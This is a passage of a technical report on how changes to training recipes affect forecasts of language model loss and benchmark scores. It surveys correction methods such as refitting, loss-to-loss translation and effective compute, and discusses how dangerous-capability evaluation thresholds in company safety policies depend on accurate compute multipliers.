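Meta's forecast of Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, is the main example of a forecast that succeeded despite recipe differences. Meta estimated the relationship between loss and task score partly from Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer, and it changed Llama 3's data mixture during the run. The forecast was still only slightly below the actual score.

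One reason may be that the target was close to the maximum score. Llama 3 405B answered about 96% of the questions correctly, so underestimating the loss's effect could cause an error of only a few points. On the invented loss-to-task link used earlier, an error of 0.03 nats changes a score of 96% by about one point, compared with nearly six points at the link's midpoint. ARC-Challenge also has only about 1,200 questions, so chance alone could account for a difference of a point.

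Including the Llama 2 models also made the extrapolation much shorter. The largest used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the link had to extend across a factor of about 45 in compute, instead of 3,800 with only the proxy runs. Meta accepted some error from mixing recipes in exchange for data on more of the S-curve.

That error may have been small because of the loss Meta chose to predict. Meta used the loss on the correct answers divided by their length in characters, which removed the difference in units between the two tokenizers. The forecast also did not rely on the relationship between general loss and answer loss, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found to be very sensitive to new data. It only required the relationship between answer loss and accuracy to carry over from Llama 2.

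The data changes during the run could still have moved the answer loss away from its predicted value. But the text Meta added probably matters less for English science questions than for a mathematics test. The repeated final phase of Marin 32B showed that benchmarks can differ greatly in how much data changes affect them, and ARC-Challenge may have been one of the less sensitive tests for Llama 3.

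Errors could also have canceled out. For any target with a new recipe,

forecast − actual loss = (forecast − loss under the old recipe) + (loss under the old recipe − actual loss)

The first term is the extrapolation error, and the second is the benefit of the new recipe. If the old curve predicts a loss 0.02 nats too low and the new recipe lowers the loss by 0.02 nats, the forecast will be exactly right, even though the developer misjudged the old recipe and ignored the effect of the new one. Meta never trained Llama 3 405B under the old recipe, so nobody can calculate the two terms separately.

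The slight underestimate fits the argument about developers' incentives, but a single small miss could just as easily come from fitting error or chance.

### Marin's mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin also preregistered a loss forecast of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Backlist, a website that ranks social media posts, reports that the run beat this forecast.

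Backlist's summary omits the final loss. A loss of 2.250 would make the forecast almost exact, while 2.200 would be a miss of 0.052 nats, nearly three times Marin's average error on the large Delphi runs. The summary also omits a description of the small runs and whether the recipe changed after them. The forecast is a good example of preregistration, but without those details it can't help separate the accuracy of forecasts under a fixed recipe from the error caused by recipe changes.

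A larger Marin run, of a model with about 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active, allows a partial check. Marin fitted a law to four smaller runs, with the loss floor set at 1.5 nats and separate constants for each stage of training. Li and Liu saved the law's forecast on August 25, 2026, when the large run was less than 4% complete. Over the next 14 measurements, the last taken when the run was 14.6% complete, the forecast missed by an average of 0.058 nats.

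This error is about three times the average for Delphi, but the two are not directly comparable. The Delphi figure is for finished models, while the larger run was still at an early stage, when the loss changes quickly, so its error could shrink later. The law was also fitted to only four smaller runs, and Li and Liu don't attribute the error to a recipe change.

Li and Liu also froze a forecast of their own, which used TabPFN, the four smaller runs and the first five measurements from the large one. Its average error was 0.022 nats, and all 14 measurements fell within its 90% interval. With only the smaller runs, TabPFN's error was 0.079 nats, worse than that of Marin's law, so the early measurements from the large run added information that the smaller runs lacked. Li and Liu settled their scoring rules after the first two results had arrived, which makes the test somewhat less strict than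 the frozen forecast suggests.

### A comparison with more control

Most of these cases differ in too many ways for their errors to show the effect of changing a recipe. The fixed-recipe group includes forecasts of loss and of difficult benchmarks, while the changed-recipe group has one benchmark near its maximum score. Meta's forecast was more accurate than Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts on several tasks, which, taken at face value, could suggest that recipe changes don't make forecasts less accurate.

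Li and Liu ran a better-controlled experiment using the DataDecide models, which come in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 data recipes with 100 tokens per parameter. They used TabPFN to predict the final loss of the models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters from records of models with up to 530 million. They did this both with and without the name of each model's data recipe in the records.

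Forecasts made with the recipe name had an average error of 0.018 nats, compared with 0.112 nats, about six times as large, for forecasts made without it. The target models and forecasting method were the same in both cases. On the steepest part of the invented loss-to-task link, these errors correspond to about 3 and 19 points of accuracy, respectively.

The experiment also shows how a forecast can look more reliable than it is. Model size explained 97.6% of the total variation in loss, so even a curve that ignored differences in training data would fit well. But among models of the same size, the recipe explained 99.2% of the remaining variation. A close fit across a wide range of sizes is mainly evidence that larger models have lower loss, which isn't enough to compare two versions of the same large model.

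The 0.112 figure probably overstates the error from a typical revision of a developer's data. Without the recipe name, TabPFN had to predict something like the average of 25 recipes, some of them very different. The loss was measured only on C4 text, which favored models trained on similar web pages. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest target used less than four times the compute of the largest model in the records. The experiment shows that the error from ignoring the recipe can exceed ordinary forecasting error, but not how much error a smaller change would cause in an extrapolation over a factor of 1,000 in compute.

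The same collection shows that forecasts can be too low even without a recipe change. When Li and Liu used TabPFN to predict average accuracy on ten tasks, with the recipe known, the error was 0.8 points for 750-million-parameter models and 2.5 points for 1-billion-parameter models. Its predictions for the larger models were too low by 2.4 points on average. Most of those models scored higher than any in the training records, and TabPFN did not extrapolate far enough. An underestimate may therefore come from a method that extrapolates too little, a better recipe, or both.

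The published cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. A developer has more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed, particularly if nobody knew about the forecast beforehand. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta published their comparisons after the results were known. Preregistration makes it harder to hide a miss, but only Marin preregistered its forecasts in these examples, and its results can't show how often other developers' forecasts succeed.

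### What a fair test would require

*DataDecide* (2025) points out that researchers who tested methods for choosing training data either trained one impressive large model on the data they chose or accurately forecast a few large models. They did not observe what would have happened with a different choice. Tests of recipe error have the same gap, and closing it requires training large models under both the old and new recipes.

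The researchers would first fit a forecast to small runs under the old recipe and publish it with its uncertainty range, the benchmarks and the scoring rules. They would then train two sets of target models with the same compute, one under the old recipe and one under the new. The forecast's error on the old-recipe models would be ordinary extrapolation error. The difference in scores between the two sets would measure the effect of the recipe change, and the new-recipe models would show how far off the uncorrected forecast was in practice.

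Delphi already has half the runs needed for such a test, with three old-recipe runs at 10^21 FLOP and three at 10^22. Training six matching runs with a new data mixture would take about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the compute of the largest Delphi run. Repeated runs matter because the effect may be small. If runs with different random seeds typically varied by 0.005 nats, three runs per recipe would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 nats, but one run per recipe could give a misleading estimate.

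The changes should be ones that developers make, such as a better web filter, a new tokenizer or a different final phase. Comparing a broad web mixture with Wikipedia alone would produce a large error but reveal little about ordinary development. Some targets should combine several changes, since gains measured separately may not add up.

The researchers should include benchmarks on which they expect middling scores, because a score near chance or near the maximum can hide a large change in loss. They should also include mathematics and programming, where changes in data have had the largest effects, and report every result instead of only an average. They would need to publish both the predicted answer loss and the predicted score to separate errors in predicting loss from errors in converting loss to a score.

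Even this test, at 10^22 FLOP, would be well below frontier scale, since Meta used about 3,800 times as much compute for Llama 3 405B. Running it at two compute budgets would at least show whether the effect of a recipe change grew or shrank between them. A frontier developer could also train one moderately large model with the old recipe each time it adopts a new one, which would cost much less than training a second flagship.

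## Can a forecast be corrected for a recipe change?

A developer can often correct a forecast for a recipe change. The most reliable way is to repeat the small runs with the new recipe. To use less compute, the developer can repeat only some of them and rely on an assumption about how much different recipes have in common, or wait for the target run to begin and use its early results. Most published tests of these methods used models far below frontier scale.

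### Refitting on new proxy runs

The developer trains a new set of proxy models with the new recipe, retunes their settings, and fits the curves again. This takes little compute compared with the target run. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder of small models used about 1% of the compute of their two targets, so at that rate three refits would use about 3%. But each refit delays the target run, which may matter more to a developer in a hurry.

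If the new proxy runs match the target's recipe, the result is an ordinary fixed-recipe forecast, with a typical error of up to about 1% for loss and often more for test scores. This assumes that the recipe is final and that small runs can reproduce everything that will happen in the large one. But late-arriving data can change the recipe, and some instabilities appear only at large scale. Testing a late training stage on a small model can even mislead, as it did in Meta's trial with benchmark training questions.

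The developer still has to take the upper part of the relationship between loss and task performance from older or outside models. Doing so is riskier after a change of data than after a change of tokenizer or architecture.

### Borrowing another family's scaling law

A developer who can't afford a full set of proxy runs could train one model with the new recipe and take the rest of the scaling law from elsewhere. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) tested this using published training records from 485 models in more than 40 families. The analysis started from the usual scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

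Checkpoints from a single run show how loss falls with training tokens, D, but not how it depends on model size, N, which never changes during the run. The researchers therefore fixed A and a at values from an earlier study and estimated E, B and b from the new model's checkpoints.

Borrowing two constants works even though the constants differ a lot between families, perhaps because they tend to vary together. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.5% of the variation between families, and families with a higher A generally had a higher a. Errors in the two borrowed constants may therefore partly cancel out over a short extrapolation.

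The method's accuracy varied widely between model families. Forecasts from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model came within 1% of the 7-billion-parameter version's loss. For OPT, an older family from Meta, forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter one. The method also failed for a family with a different architecture, in which one part of the model reads the input and another writes the output.

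Training a single model can also take a lot of compute. If the 1-billion-parameter model trains on as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter target, it uses a seventh of the target's compute, far more than Bhagia and colleagues' whole ladder. The method makes most sense when a suitable smaller model already exists.

Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best that scaling laws typically achieve, partly because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its loss by up to 3.5%. They argue that even larger errors are acceptable for many decisions, since published experiments on pretraining choices usually report differences of 4% to 50%. Capability forecasts need smaller errors than that. At a loss of 2.3 nats, 4% is 0.09 nats, which corresponds to about 16 points of accuracy at the midpoint of this report's invented loss-to-task link. Delphi's developers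 predicted loss much more accurately by controlling the recipe closely.

Some of their practical advice applies to any refit. They recommend using at least five models, which can be small, because one unusual run can distort a fit to fewer. They also found that including intermediate checkpoints made forecasts more accurate, even though the learning rate has not finished declining at those points. Checkpoints from the start of training were an exception. For OPT and Pythia, another open family, leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

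### Translating losses between datasets

When only the training data changes, a developer can reuse the old runs by learning how losses on the old data correspond to losses on the new. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed the formula

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, the first trained on the old dataset and the second on the new one. E₀ and E₁ are the floors of those losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the two datasets have the same scaling exponents and differ only in their coefficients and floors. Otherwise, the translation multiplies both exponents by κ.

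The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the small runs on the old dataset, along with a large run or a reliable forecast of one.
2. Train a few small models on the new dataset, matching the sizes and training lengths of some of the old ones.
3. Fit K, κ and E₁ to the matched pairs.
4. Put the large model's loss on the old dataset into the formula.

In the basic version, each model's loss is measured on text from its own training dataset, so a lower loss doesn't mean the new dataset is better. For a capability forecast, the developer measures L₁ on benchmark answers instead. L₀ can then be the old model's loss on the same answers or its training loss.

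Suppose the old recipe's excess loss is 1 nat at the largest proxy run and 0.631 nats at the target, and pairs of small runs give K = 0.95, κ = 1.05 and a new floor of 1.72, up from 1.70. The target's forecast excess loss is then 0.95 × 0.631^1.05 = 0.586 nats, and its forecast loss is 2.31 instead of 2.33. At the largest proxy run, the new dataset lowers the loss by 0.03 nats, slightly more than the improvement forecast for the target.

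The researchers trained 88 models on each of six datasets, from educational web pages to pure computer code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Across pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The translated scaling law, using only eight runs on a new dataset, fitted all 88 of that dataset's models almost as well as a law estimated from all 88. A law estimated from the eight runs alone fitted less well, and in one case very badly.

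A harder test was to forecast the benchmark loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. The table shows the average errors that *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports for five dataset changes, all starting from FineWeb-Edu.

| Benchmark loss | No correction | Curve fitted to eight new runs | Translated from the old model's training loss | Translated from the old model's benchmark loss |
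|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 24.8% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| MMLU, humanities | 11.0% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 11.5% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The "no correction" column gives the error from assuming that the new model will have the same loss as a large model trained on the old data. That loss was measured rather than forecast, so the column isolates the effect of changing the data. Errors of 9% to 25% are very large, but so were the data changes, which included switching from web pages to pure code. A developer who only improves a web filter should expect a much smaller effect.

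Most of the improvement came from having any new runs. A simple curve fitted to the eight new runs removed about 40% to 80% of the error, and translating from the old model's training loss did better than that curve on three of the four benchmarks. Translating from benchmark loss was less reliable, probably because noise in those losses affects both sides of the formula.

The method depends on good estimates of the loss floors, and the researchers think poor estimates are the most likely cause of failure beyond 20 times the compute. They also warn that a translation stops being valid if the architecture or training algorithm changes. Even when only the data changes, the formula may be inaccurate, because it implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for every dataset, and Ardalani and colleagues' fits suggest that it differs. If the target is larger than any previous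 model, L₀ is itself a forecast, and its error carries over into the translation.

### Pooling models with different recipes

Public models differ in almost every part of their recipes, which makes them a poor basis for an ordinary scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to make use of this variety. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and found that one weighted average of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages together explained about 97%.

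They treat these averages as measures of underlying capability, S, and use two equations:

S = θ·log C + ν

σ⁻¹(error on a new task) = β·S + α

C is training compute, and σ⁻¹ converts an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The constants θ and ν are specific to each family and describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability, while α and β are the same for every family. A recipe change should therefore affect only the first equation. A developer could estimate θ and ν from a few small models trained with the new recipe and take the second equation from public models.

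The researchers reported that this approach predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also suggested that evaluating 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough for a new task. But a recipe change is more likely to break the central assumption than any other. If new training data improves programming much more than the standard benchmarks suggest, or if reinforcement learning improves reasoning in a way that few earlier models did, the relation between S and the new task will change.

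A more recent approach is to estimate how good a model could become with the best available post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, such that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it. They call this curve a capability boundary. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

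The researchers fitted boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually three months later. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics boundary kept rising, and the instruction-following boundary also moved somewhat.

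That 2-point error is in the share of models, not in test scores. If 96% of new models fall below the boundary instead of 98%, twice as many as intended exceed it, and the measure doesn't show how far above it they score. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The tests covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that the boundaries held for a few months but not that they can be extrapolated to larger models.

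Over longer periods, the changes were much greater. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this could come from longer training, since models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. Even so, a boundary that is stable from one quarter to the next may not be a good guide to a model two years away.

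An upper limit is useful for safety planning, where the most capable version of a model matters more than the average one. But the boundary reflects only the recipes in use when the models were released. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary, and that this would show up when later models exceed the old one. The method can therefore detect such a change only after someone has trained those models.

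### Learned predictors

Researchers can train a neural network on records of earlier training runs instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network called NeuNeu. It predicts a model's later benchmark accuracies, with a range of uncertainty, from the accuracies so far, the amount of compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

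The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from the DataDecide collection, which covered 24 datasets and models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then tested it on new random seeds, an unseen dataset, and two unseen model families. These were Pythia, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with an older type of layer that processes text in sequence.

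Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve linking loss to accuracy, even though the curve used each model's actual later loss and NeuNeu's forecasts used only early results. The curve's errors were about four times as large on the two unfamiliar families as on new random seeds of a familiar recipe. This is some of the clearest evidence that a loss-to-task link fitted to one group of recipes can fail on another, although those tests changed the data, size and architecture together.

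Errors averaged over many small models can look less important than they are, because scores on some tasks hardly changed. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points, but guessing the average score of the training runs gave an error of only 3.9. The improvement was much greater on HellaSwag, where NeuNeu reduced the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of NeuNeu's advantage over the S-shaped link to using earlier accuracies and a more flexible model, and the rest to the token probabilities.

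NeuNeu needs results from the first 20% of the target run, so it can't forecast before training. It should work best when early accuracies are informative, which they often aren't on difficult tasks. All the tests used classification tasks, so it is unknown how accurately NeuNeu forecasts a model's performance at writing programs or acting as an agent.

For difficult tasks, Patel and colleagues instead give a model a worked solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step of a good solution. From one pass through the solution, they calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the next token is among the model's top five choices.

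These statistics work well for comparing recipes. Across 18 reasoning models from six families, a combination of the statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on benchmarks not used to choose it. Loss on general web text had a correlation of 0.36. In another test, researchers trained very small models on 25 datasets and, for more than 85% of dataset pairs, correctly predicted which dataset would give a better 1-billion-parameter model. The small models used about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Training small models at a very low learning rate can also improve such rankings.

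The evidence is more limited for forecasting an actual score. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, 18 times as far into training. Their average error on ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a science test, its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast based on compute was almost exact. All the results come from a single training run, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models.

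### Forecasting again during the target run

Once the target run is under way, its loss reflects many of the recipe changes made before it started, so a developer can extend its loss curve without working out the effect of each change. Choshen and colleagues found that about 30% of a run is generally enough to estimate its final loss. Model size is already fixed, so the forecaster only has to predict the effect of more training tokens. Li and Liu's forecast for a large Marin run improved greatly once it included five early measurements.

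This adds almost nothing to the cost of the run, but the forecast comes late. A forecast made 30% of the way through a 90-day run leaves about two months to prepare for a dangerous capability. By then the developer has used nearly a third of the compute, so the forecast can't help it decide whether to start the run.

Extending the curve also assumes that the rest of the run will resemble the beginning. Suppose a developer trains on web pages for 80% of a run and then switches to a mixture with much more mathematics and code. The first third of the run contains no information about the new mixture, so a forecast based on it estimates what the model would have achieved without the switch and misses the switch's full effect. The two versions of Marin 32B differed only in their final phase, so a forecast from the first third would have been the same for both, but their HumanEval scores ended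 more than 13 points apart.

The planned decline in the learning rate causes a similar problem, but the developer can estimate the resulting drop in loss from earlier runs with the same schedule. To test a data switch, the developer can copy a checkpoint, train the copy briefly on the planned final mixture, and measure the result. If the checkpoint comes from the target run, the developer doesn't have to extrapolate from a small model to a large one, but still has to extrapolate from a partly trained model to a finished one.

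A forecaster who knows about a later change might also be able to predict its effect from a description. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of a training curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They collected 682 runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On loss curves, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a typical error about a third as large as the error from assuming the loss would stay at its last observed value. The best curve-fitting method did almost as well. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are much noisier, language models had a clear advantage.

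In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of the changes and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time. The experiment tested predictions of which run would do better, not by how much, and it didn't involve a data switch. Still, it suggests that a written plan of later changes could make a mid-run forecast more accurate.

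Predicting which runs will fail is harder, and none of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested could do it reliably. Marin 32B's early training also looked mostly normal, so a smooth start is weak evidence that a large run will finish without emergency changes.

### Effective compute

Developers can also summarize recipe improvements as effective compute, which is the run's actual compute multiplied by the compute multiplier of its recipe. To calculate it, they:

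1. choose a reference recipe and fit its scaling law;
2. train models with the new recipe and find how much compute the reference recipe would need to reach the same loss;
3. divide that amount by the compute the new models used, which gives the multiplier;
4. multiply the target's planned compute by this number and look up the result on the reference curve.

If the target uses 10^24 FLOP and the multiplier is 2, its effective compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. In the worked example, this lowers the predicted loss from 2.33 to 2.31. The calculation requires no runs beyond those needed to measure the multiplier, and it lets a developer compare models from different years on one scale.

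Correcting a forecast with a single multiplier works only if the improvement is the same at every scale. In the earlier example with a higher exponent, a developer who used the multiplier measured at the largest proxy run would make no correction. Multiplying separately measured gains can cause the opposite error, as Gundlach and colleagues' results showed.

The multiplier also has to be the same for every task. Suppose a new data mixture has a multiplier of 1.2 on general text but 10 on mathematics. With 10^24 FLOP of actual compute, the general multiplier gives an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the invented loss-to-task link then predicts 58% on a mathematics benchmark. The mathematics multiplier gives the correct effective compute, 10^25 FLOP, and a prediction of 69%. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such differences are common, since the boundary for 13-billion-parameter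 models rose far more in mathematics than in general knowledge.

These differences matter for safety because companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every twofold increase. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised these documents.

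Such a rule is more sensible than counting actual compute, because a better recipe can make a model more capable without any increase in FLOP. But it depends on an accurate multiplier. Suppose a company doubles its actual compute and estimates that its new recipe has a multiplier of 1.5. Effective compute has tripled, so a rule that requires a new evaluation after a fourfold increase doesn't yet apply. If the multiplier for a dangerous skill is really 3, effective compute for that skill has risen sixfold, and the company would pass the fourfold threshold without testing the model.

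Anthropic's October 2024 version partly addressed this by tying the fourfold threshold to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. It also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, which a measure of pretraining compute could miss. The time limit is crude, but it doesn't depend on estimating a multiplier correctly.

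Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they expect to develop a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Planned recipe changes would fit among those assumptions. A useful explanation would list each change since the proxy runs, its estimated effect on the relevant skill and the largest scale at which the company has measured that effect.

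### Freezing the recipe

A developer could also avoid needing a correction by keeping the recipe fixed after the proxy runs. This would remove recipe error but leave the ordinary errors of extrapolation. The developer would also have to give up any recipe improvements discovered in the meantime.

In the worked example, ignoring a doubling of compute efficiency causes an error of 0.021 nats at the target. Freezing the recipe removes that error, but the developer then needs twice as much compute, an extra 10^24 FLOP, to match the loss that the better recipe would have achieved. A new set of proxy runs at 1% of the target's compute would use 10^22 FLOP. Refitting therefore takes about a hundredth of the extra compute needed if the developer forgoes the improvement, provided that the developer can measure the improvement's effect in small runs. If only one company froze its recipe, it would also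 fall behind its competitors.

Freezing the recipe makes more sense late in a project. Once the target run has started, there may be no time for new proxy runs, and a change that lowers the loss by 0.003 nats may not justify the added uncertainty. The developer could set a deadline before the final proxy runs and save later ideas for the next model. Under that rule, the Trinity Large team would have had to wait until its next model to introduce its better method of mixing documents.

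Any such rule needs an exception for emergencies like those at Marin 32B and Trinity Large, since no developer would abandon a frontier run to protect a forecast. It may be more realistic to freeze only the data mixture and final training phase in advance, and still allow repairs to an unstable run. Data changes have caused the largest measured shifts in the relationship between loss and test scores, so freezing the data would remove much of the error that is hardest to correct.
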